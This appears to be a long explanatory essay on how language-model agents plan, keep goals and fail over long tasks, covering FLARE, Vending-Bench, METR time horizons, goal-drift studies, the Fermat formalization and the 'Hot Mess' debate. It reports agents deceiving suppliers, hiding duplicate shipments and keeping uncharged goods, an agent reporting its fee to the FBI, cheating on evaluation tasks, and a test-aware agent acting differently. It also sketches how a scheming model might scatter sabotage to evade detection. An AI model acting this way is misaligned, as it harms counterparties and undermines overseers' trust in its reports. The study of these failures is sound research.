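- *Single step* takes the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total of such scores.
- *Lookahead* simulates two steps from each option, choosing the second step greedily.
- *FLARE* (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) uses Monte Carlo tree search.

At each decision, FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three steps. A language model proposes at most eight options in each state and scores whole simulated paths by comparing them with one another. FLARE passes these scores back to the first step of each path, takes the best first step and plans again from the new state.

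To find out where agents go wrong, the researchers labeled some first steps *myopic traps*. A trap has one of the highest immediate scores but leads to a region where there is no answer or the path to one is much longer, even though another first step would have worked. The table gives averages over three question sets, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, the set with the lowest scores.

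| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The differences between methods disappeared when all agents had to take a correct first step, and every method failed when their first step had to be a trap. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from the first choice.

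The trap figures favour lookahead by design, because a trap must do well on the immediate score that the single-step method uses. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and lookahead improved it greatly. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o with the single-step method in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 percentage points of it in the sixth.

However, these tasks are short. Questions in ComplexWebQuestions typically need two to four links, and those in another of the three sets need only one or two. A three-step search therefore often reaches the answer, so the results show the benefit of seeing the end of a short task more than the ability to pursue a distant goal.

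### What the proofs assume

Wang and colleagues support their experiments with three propositions. The first is the result on greedy policies, and the second extends it to beam search. For any B, a search that keeps B partial paths fails on an example with B + 1 useless first steps that score 1 and only one good first step, which scores 0. The search drops the good step immediately.

According to the third proposition, one step of lookahead is enough to choose correctly in the simplest version of this situation, where one action leads to a dead end and the other to a reward. But in the proof, the agent adds the rewards of two steps, the action itself and the one after it. If it counted only the first reward, both actions would score zero and the agent would fall back on the misleading score. In the usual terms, the agent needs a lookahead depth of two.

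Deeper search also fails if the reward is far enough away. In a task of H steps, where no single reward is larger than R_max, there is an environment in which an agent with lookahead depth k and no leaf value falls short of the best return by at least

$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses a series of forks. Both paths at each fork pay nothing for k steps, and then one of them pays R_max. The agent can't see this payment when it chooses, so it follows the misleading score and takes the wrong path every time. In a task of 100 steps, it loses 24 rewards with a depth of 3, 9 with a depth of 9 and 1 with a depth of 49.

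Each of these proofs uses an environment in which the agent's score is misleading. The proof for greedy policies constructs such an environment for a given score, while the proofs for beam search and deeper lookahead choose both the environment and the score. A language model reads a description of its task, so its scores can change with the task. If those scores accurately reflected long-run value, a greedy choice would be optimal, for the same reason that one-step lookahead is optimal with exact leaf values. The propositions show that a good immediate score guarantees nothing about later results, but they do not show that an actual language model's scores are misleading.

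Wang and colleagues also assume that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. This is true of their single-step method, which picks the option with the highest immediate score. But a model that writes a long trace before acting could compare several futures there and choose its action based on the comparison. The four-in-a-row results are some evidence that models often don't do this, but they come from one game.

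Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that a trained model may act on the lookahead it writes out. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an agent completes chores through a long series of actions. FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before it acts reached 77.4% without a search program, a difference from FLARE of less than one task out of the 200 used. Wang and colleagues credit this model with partial lookahead and partial value backup, which makes it hard to maintain that reasoning in text can't amount to planning.

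FLARE is a form of chained lookahead in which the language model's scores for unfinished paths can act as leaf values. Its success is evidence that short calculations work much better when later results affect the first choice, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a long plan. In many of FLARE's remaining failures, the agent kept returning to places it had already visited or stopped too early. An agent that starts a new calculation at every step is prone to such loops unless its state or scores record progress.

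The gains from FLARE also don't settle why the models in four-in-a-row ignored their deeper lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to pass values back through a long text, or that it may have learned to give distant positions little weight because it often gets them wrong. Discounting them would then be sensible, since planning further ahead with an inaccurate world model can make decisions worse. FLARE removes both problems in the question-answering tests, because it takes each simulated state from the real graph and passes the values back itself. Giving a model correct future positions and leaving it to weigh them would separate the two explanations, but only if the model used those positions. Many agents with access to a simulator made no use of it.

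## How long do language-model agents keep to one goal?

Unlike a player of four-in-a-row, who sees the whole position at every turn, an agent that runs a business for a simulated year sees only part of its situation. By the hundredth day, most of what it has read and done may lie outside the text that the model receives. Whether the agent still works towards its original goal depends on what carries that goal from one step to the next.

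### How an agent carries its goal

In each round, the model receives a text called its *context*, which usually starts with the user's instruction, so the model rereads its goal every time. The context grows with every action and result until it reaches a limit, and the software must then drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. A summary can preserve the goal but lose a condition attached to it. For example, if a user asks for a cheap flight and later mentions that they can't travel on a Friday, an agent that continues from the summary "find a cheap flight" may well book one for Friday.

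Many agents can also write notes to a file. The notes remain when earlier text is removed from the context, but they help only if the agent rereads them. A check outside the model, such as a bank balance, a set of software tests or a proof checker, also helps because it shows the state of the work even if the earlier steps are no longer in the context.

The plan may therefore be stored in a file rather than in the model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 separate sessions, and only the shared code lasted from the first to the last. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code, about 50 per session, and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

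An agent can move such a project forward without any plan for the whole if it opens the project, finds a program that fails to compile, fixes it and stops. The code preserves earlier progress for the next agent to build on, just as a chess position preserves the progress of earlier moves for the next search. A long and successful project is therefore weak evidence of a long plan inside the model. Someone could also redirect the agents by editing the project's files, without changing the model.

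### Derailed runs in the first Vending-Bench

Early agents often failed at long tasks made up of easy steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business with $500 in the bank and a fee of $2 a day. The agent emailed suppliers, restocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad and two other stores. A full run lasted 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

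| Player | Mean net worth at the end | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Average day on which memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
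| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average but sold nothing in one run. Most failures began when the agent ordered a restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later that day, so the restock failed. A person would have tried again the next morning, but in its shortest run Sonnet decided that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them. Agents rarely recovered, though a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up noticed the date on a delivery email more than 800 messages later and resumed sales.

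Each of these agents formed a false belief about the state of the business and based its later actions on that belief. None had simply lost its instruction, because the software kept prompting it to continue the mission.

Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory does not explain the failures. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day the memory filled up. But leaving out just one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even the higher figure would not show that a full memory causes failure, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its memory early and also reaches the end of its run early.

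The timing of the failures is better evidence. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory of GPT-4o mini between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. A larger memory did not change how much the agents used their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never retrieved it, although writing it may have helped Sonnet reason.

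### Vending-Bench 2

Agents now mostly avoid the failures of early 2025 on this kind of task. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a year of business and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Petersson (2026) compared it with other agent tests that ran to 175 turns or fewer in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*. In the new version, suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, and their score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

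Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017 in early 2026 on a benchmark that Andon Labs built to measure coherence. Andon Labs said of coherence, "The best models don't struggle with this anymore" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*), and said that this model stood out for its negotiating and pricing. On its results page, the company reports that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance.

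Scores have since doubled. These are average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and from the November standings in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report:

| Model | Balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
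| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best result in the table.

A lower score no longer means that an agent lost track of its goal. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, partly because it recognised the test. 新智元 reports that it recalled the benchmark's paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of an exam. It placed small orders that earned no wholesale discount and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation, and the report also mentions weak memory.

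An agent can score high by steadily pursuing the wrong thing. Under the instructions, only the bank balance counts, and several agents took this literally. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. With such a policy in its notes, an agent can follow it for months without having to come up with it again.

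Real businesses have so far proved harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses in the first round lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, because it spent little. Inaction was the best strategy the models tried over 77 hours, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agent would pursue profit best over a year.

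### METR's task time horizon

Vending-Bench tests agents on one kind of task over a long period. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, instead measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

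METR mostly finds these lengths by paying skilled people to do the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, for example, the agent would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

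The curve is an average, and an agent's success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The earlier figure was about 14.5 hours, before METR corrected an error. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that time, METR had not published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so these numbers are well out of date for the best models.

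In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that mainly determined the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged set was nearly too easy for the best models. If an agent succeeds on almost every task, the data hardly constrain the task length at which it would start to fail half the time. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

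In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guesses that agents' time horizon on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it, but questions whether the concept still works at that scale. This is because a typical one-hour task, such as finding the cause of one failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas weeks of work can often be split into separate parts.

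METR already excludes the clearest cases of long work that is just many separate short tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is repairing a complicated system in which each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has been tried.

Such a task requires memory, but it need not require deep lookahead. An agent could complete 12 hours of human-equivalent work by repeatedly running the tests, repairing the first fault and recording what it tried, without simulating more than a step or two ahead. A chess problem with a forced win in ten moves may take an expert only five minutes, but solving it by calculation requires looking 19 plies ahead. METR says the time horizon measures a task's difficulty. It doesn't measure how long an agent spends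 working, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### Goal drift under pressure

A successful task result also doesn't show what the agent would have done if something had drawn it towards another goal. Experiments on *goal drift*, a shift in an agent's behaviour away from its original goal, deliberately introduce such influences.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested agents in simulated stock trading. Each agent received an explicit goal in its instructions, then faced pressure from its surroundings to pursue a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

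As the context grew longer, agents became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift from the goal. If an agent has made fifty trades of one kind, its context contains one statement of the goal and fifty examples of that trade. Language models learn in training to continue patterns in text, so the examples can come to outweigh the stated goal. This would explain how an agent can drift even though its goal is still in the context.

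Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put them in the same trading simulation, where they largely kept to their goals even under adversarial pressure. It then had them take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. The newer models read the weaker agent's record as the history of their own task and often kept drifting in the same direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

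Some of this behavior may be reasonable, because the record is ambiguous. An agent that finds fifty trades that conflict with its instructions might infer that someone changed the goal and that the message is missing. But if the original goal still stands, continuing to trade that way is drift rather than revision, as distinguished earlier. An agent in doubt could ask or return to its instructions.

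The result matters in practice because agents often start from records of earlier work. A company may use a cheap model for most of a job and a stronger one for the hard parts, or start each day's session from a summary of the day before. Testing the stronger model from a clean start would then overstate how well it keeps to its goal. The concern also applies to sessions that are never reset, the setting that Froger and colleagues (2026) examine, because an early deviation can stay in the context as an example for later choices. Starting a fresh session from the original instruction removes that example, but the agent also loses everything useful it had learned, unless it has kept good notes.

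### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The 2026 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the largest coherent projects that AI agents have completed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Formalizing it means writing out every step, even the obvious ones, in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years.

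Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes how dozens of agents completed a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August. The agents used an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500.

The first attempts had some early success but failed in a familiar way when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic's researchers then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

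For example, suppose the goal is theorem T, and an agent shows that T follows from two simpler statements, A and B. The platform records A and B as open, along with the finished proof that they imply T. One agent can work on A while another works on B, and either may split its statement further. Once agents prove both, T is proved as well. An agent with no memory of the project can look up which statements are open and what depends on them, then pick one to work on.

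The graph of statements holds the long plan, and each agent works on a much shorter piece of it. The project used about six billion output tokens, an average of about 200,000 per theorem. Some theorems surely took far more, and agents needed mathematical judgement to decide how to split a hard statement. But no agent had to keep 11 days of work in its context. Anthropic says the graph was especially useful against memory degradation.

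The record before and after the move to Prove2Me is the closest thing here to an experiment on keeping a plan outside the model. But the platform also made checking faster and let agents search for theorems others had already proved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the external plan. The failed attempts also helped, contributing about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

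### Direction, division of labour and checking

People contributed little mathematics during the run. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave occasional short instructions about priorities, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. People had contributed more beforehand. They chose the goal, and the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that mathematicians had already published. Peng's group had also built the platform, and people changed the method after the failed attempts. A vending machine agent that went off course in 2025 had nobody to change its method.

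Dividing the work made it faster and may also have limited drift. An agent that wastes a day on a useless approach delays only the statement it is trying to prove. This works because an agent proving one statement needs to know exactly what that statement says, but not how another agent will prove a different one. Few businesses can be divided so cleanly, because the price an agent sets on Monday affects how much stock it needs on Thursday.

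Checking probably mattered most. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an agent learns of a mistake while it is still working on that theorem, and the mistake cannot carry over into the next one. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, an agent that wrongly believed its goods had arrived could keep acting on that belief for the rest of the run.

Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one people intended, so an agent under pressure to finish might prove an easier one that looks similar. Anthropic guarded against this at the top of the graph by using a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The proof also relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A badly chosen definition lower in the graph could therefore waste effort but could not make the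 result false.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the method on a smaller scale. Agents running on three personal subscriptions worked together through Prove2Me and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

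## What goes wrong when agents fail at long tasks?

Agents fail at long tasks for different reasons, which need different remedies, though most failures look alike from outside because the work ends up unfinished or wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 500 customer records into a new database. The agent might fail because of *short reach* if it designs the database with room for only one address per customer and record 300 has two. It might understand every record but occasionally copy a digit wrongly, so that *slips* accumulate. It might be *randomly inconsistent*, merging duplicate records in one run and keeping both copies in the next. Or its *goal might change* halfway through, so that it tries only to make the two databases show the same number of records, and deletes some to do so.

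One failed run is seldom enough to tell which of these happened. Comparing several runs of the same task helps, because each cause should produce a different pattern across them.

| Cause | Pattern over several runs | What makes failure more likely | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reach | the same mistake at the same kind of choice | a long delay between a choice and its consequences | deeper lookahead or better leaf values |
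| Accumulated slips | unrelated mistakes in different places | more steps | checking every step |
| Random inconsistency | different results from the same start | hard or ambiguous decisions | combining several attempts |
| Changed goal | later actions fit together but serve another outcome | pressure or misleading examples in the context | restating the original goal |

The causes can also combine. Slips are one source of inconsistency between runs. In the first Vending-Bench, a small slip about a delivery date gave some agents a false belief that shaped everything they did afterwards.

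### How small slips add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps do not affect one another, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes H steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, so

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete. If the agent has to succeed 99% of the time instead, it can manage only about 10 steps with p = 0.999.

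*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A seemingly trivial improvement in step accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles H from 69 to 138. Similarly, if a checker catches nine in ten errors and the agent corrects them, an agent with 99% step accuracy performs like one with 99.9%. Lean was the checker for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

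Sinha and colleagues then tested whether slips alone can ruin a long task. An agent may also fail because it plans badly or lacks knowledge, so they gave each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was given as a word in each turn, and the model only had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

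The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy was the same on every turn, that would mean it got at most about 95.5% of turns right.

However, accuracy fell as the turns went on. The growing context might have caused this by itself, or the models might have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To find out, the researchers rewrote the models' history. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers increased the share of wrong answers in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. It resembles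 the way agents in the goal-drift experiments continued patterns in their context, although here the goal never changed.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Their software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn separately. For models without reasoning, removing old turns from the context reduced the effect of earlier errors, but asking the models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

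Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, the last three figures correspond to step accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

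Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. There is only one correct next step, and the score doesn't account for agents that notice and repair their errors. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, the models they tested failed even though they had the whole plan, so failing a long task is not by itself evidence of short lookahead.

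### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and the half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would complete half of all 10-hour tasks and a quarter of 20-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted the early METR data well. This may be because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

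Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant risk in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports a new analysis that fitted a Weibull distribution to the data. This adds a second parameter, k, which allows the risk to change over time. In terms of the 50% time horizon,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The risk is constant when k = 1 and declines as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a 50% time horizon of 10 hours.

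| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

At the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Newer models had a lower overall risk of failure, but their k had hardly changed. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because it had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. The estimate did not show this, which Ord finds puzzling and suggests may be due to noise.

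The risk of failure can fall over time even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 10% risk. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the safer tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, although no task has become safer. This may explain why the risk seems to fall in METR's data even though accuracy fell with every turn in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The experiment followed models through one uniform task, whereas METR's curve combines many different tasks in which agents can often recover from mistakes.

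Ord's revised model, a Weibull model, fits the data almost as well as METR's logistic curve, but the two differ at high reliability. The Weibull estimate of the longest task that an agent can complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth of METR's, and the data are not enough to show which is right.

### Errors that differ from run to run

These models record whether an agent failed, but not whether it would fail in the same way again. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures this by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into squared bias and variance. It defines *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance:

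$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose a coding agent has to pass two tests. If it always passes the first and always fails the second, its failures are consistent, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If it instead passes each test in half of its runs, its average score is the same, but each test has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 50%. In coding, a high value therefore means that the agent often passes the tests it fails in one run when it is run again.

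The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), on fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and on questions about AI risk, such as whether they would resist being shut down. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

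In every setting, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The half with longer reasoning (or more actions, in SWE-bench) was about as accurate as the other half, but its errors were clearly more scattered. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the effect of length its most robust finding.

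Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as scattered as the smaller models' errors, or slightly more so. In the optimiser experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a GPQA question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. An agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

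### Can an agent with a goal make scattered errors?

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably not look like the pursuit of any stable goal. Critics dispute that scattered errors imply the absence of a goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the paper's measure of incoherence doesn't capture how often a model errs. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

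An agent may also vary its behaviour because that serves its goal. One comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that the best strategy in many games is partly random. For example, a good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves from match to match while still trying to win.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that a model that schemes against its developers would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome they do not want. This is true only if the test measures that outcome. An agent that secretly wants to delay a software project might break a different function each time to avoid suspicion. The delay would be consistent, but a score based on which tests fail would show mostly variance. RobertM adds that a deceptive model might behave well during testing.

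Another commenter defended the study's reasoning. A capable model with a fixed wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and have little reason to act at random, so scattered failures are some evidence that a model has no such goal. But the commenter called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. That seems about right, since every test had a known correct answer and gave the model little opportunity to pursue a hidden aim over time.

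Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the blog post announcing the study were sloppy, and the authors revised it. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein still argues that scattered errors would be much better than consistent ones, because an unwanted goal that differs between copies of a model, or from one day to the next, is less likely to lead to coordinated harm.

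*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that the scatter may grow with length because of the questions, not the models. A long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so answers reached through long chains would vary more no matter who gave them. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions well, but it fits SWE-bench less obviously because the agent there doesn't choose from a list.

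*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that one number covers three kinds of failure: losing track of information in a long context, never looking for needed information, and having the information but weighing it wrongly. The essay predicts that the first kind accounts for most of the number's growth as tasks get longer. If so, repeating the important information just before a decision should prevent most of these failures. The essay proposes this as an experiment but reports no results.

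### Is badly structured code a sign of short reach?

Mistakes in execution and inconsistent actions can ruin a task even when the agent's plan is good. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can also succeed at every step and still make later steps harder. Software development is a natural test for this problem, because a quick solution can leave code that is hard to change later.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet a new specification. It could not see later specifications, the hidden tests or its earlier conversations. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other programming languages and searches for patterns in the structure of code. An agent that builds its first version around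 Python has to rewrite much of it, which it could have avoided by keeping the language-specific parts separate.

The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. For each function f, they calculated

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where CC, the *cyclomatic complexity*, counts the independent paths through the function. *Structural erosion* is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program with one function of 100 lines and a CC of 20 (mass 200), and ten functions of 25 lines and a CC of 2 (mass 10 each), has an erosion of 67%.

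Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated nearly the same two branches for each of seven options. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the stages.

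The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects. The comparison is loose because the agents were building small new programs as instructed, while most of the human projects had maintainers who chose what to add and when.

The agents may have shown this pattern because they had no reason to write maintainable code, rather than because they were myopic. The standard prompt contained an instruction to implement the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do," with no mention of further stages. An agent that could foresee every consequence of its code might still write the quickest solution if its objective ended with the current stage. In that case, the result reflects a short-term objective and is little evidence of how far ahead the agent calculates.

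Results from other prompts partly support this explanation. When the researchers asked for clean code without overgrown functions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could write better-structured code but did so only when asked. With this prompt, it also passed all tests at fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. In most cases, the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

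That continued decline might be a sign of short reach, or it might be a result of the prompt. From the second stage on, the prompt told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages them from reorganising old code. The decline also continued under a second prompt, which told agents to plan first and to improve the code's structure at the end. This is better evidence of a real weakness, although these agents also didn't know that more stages would follow.

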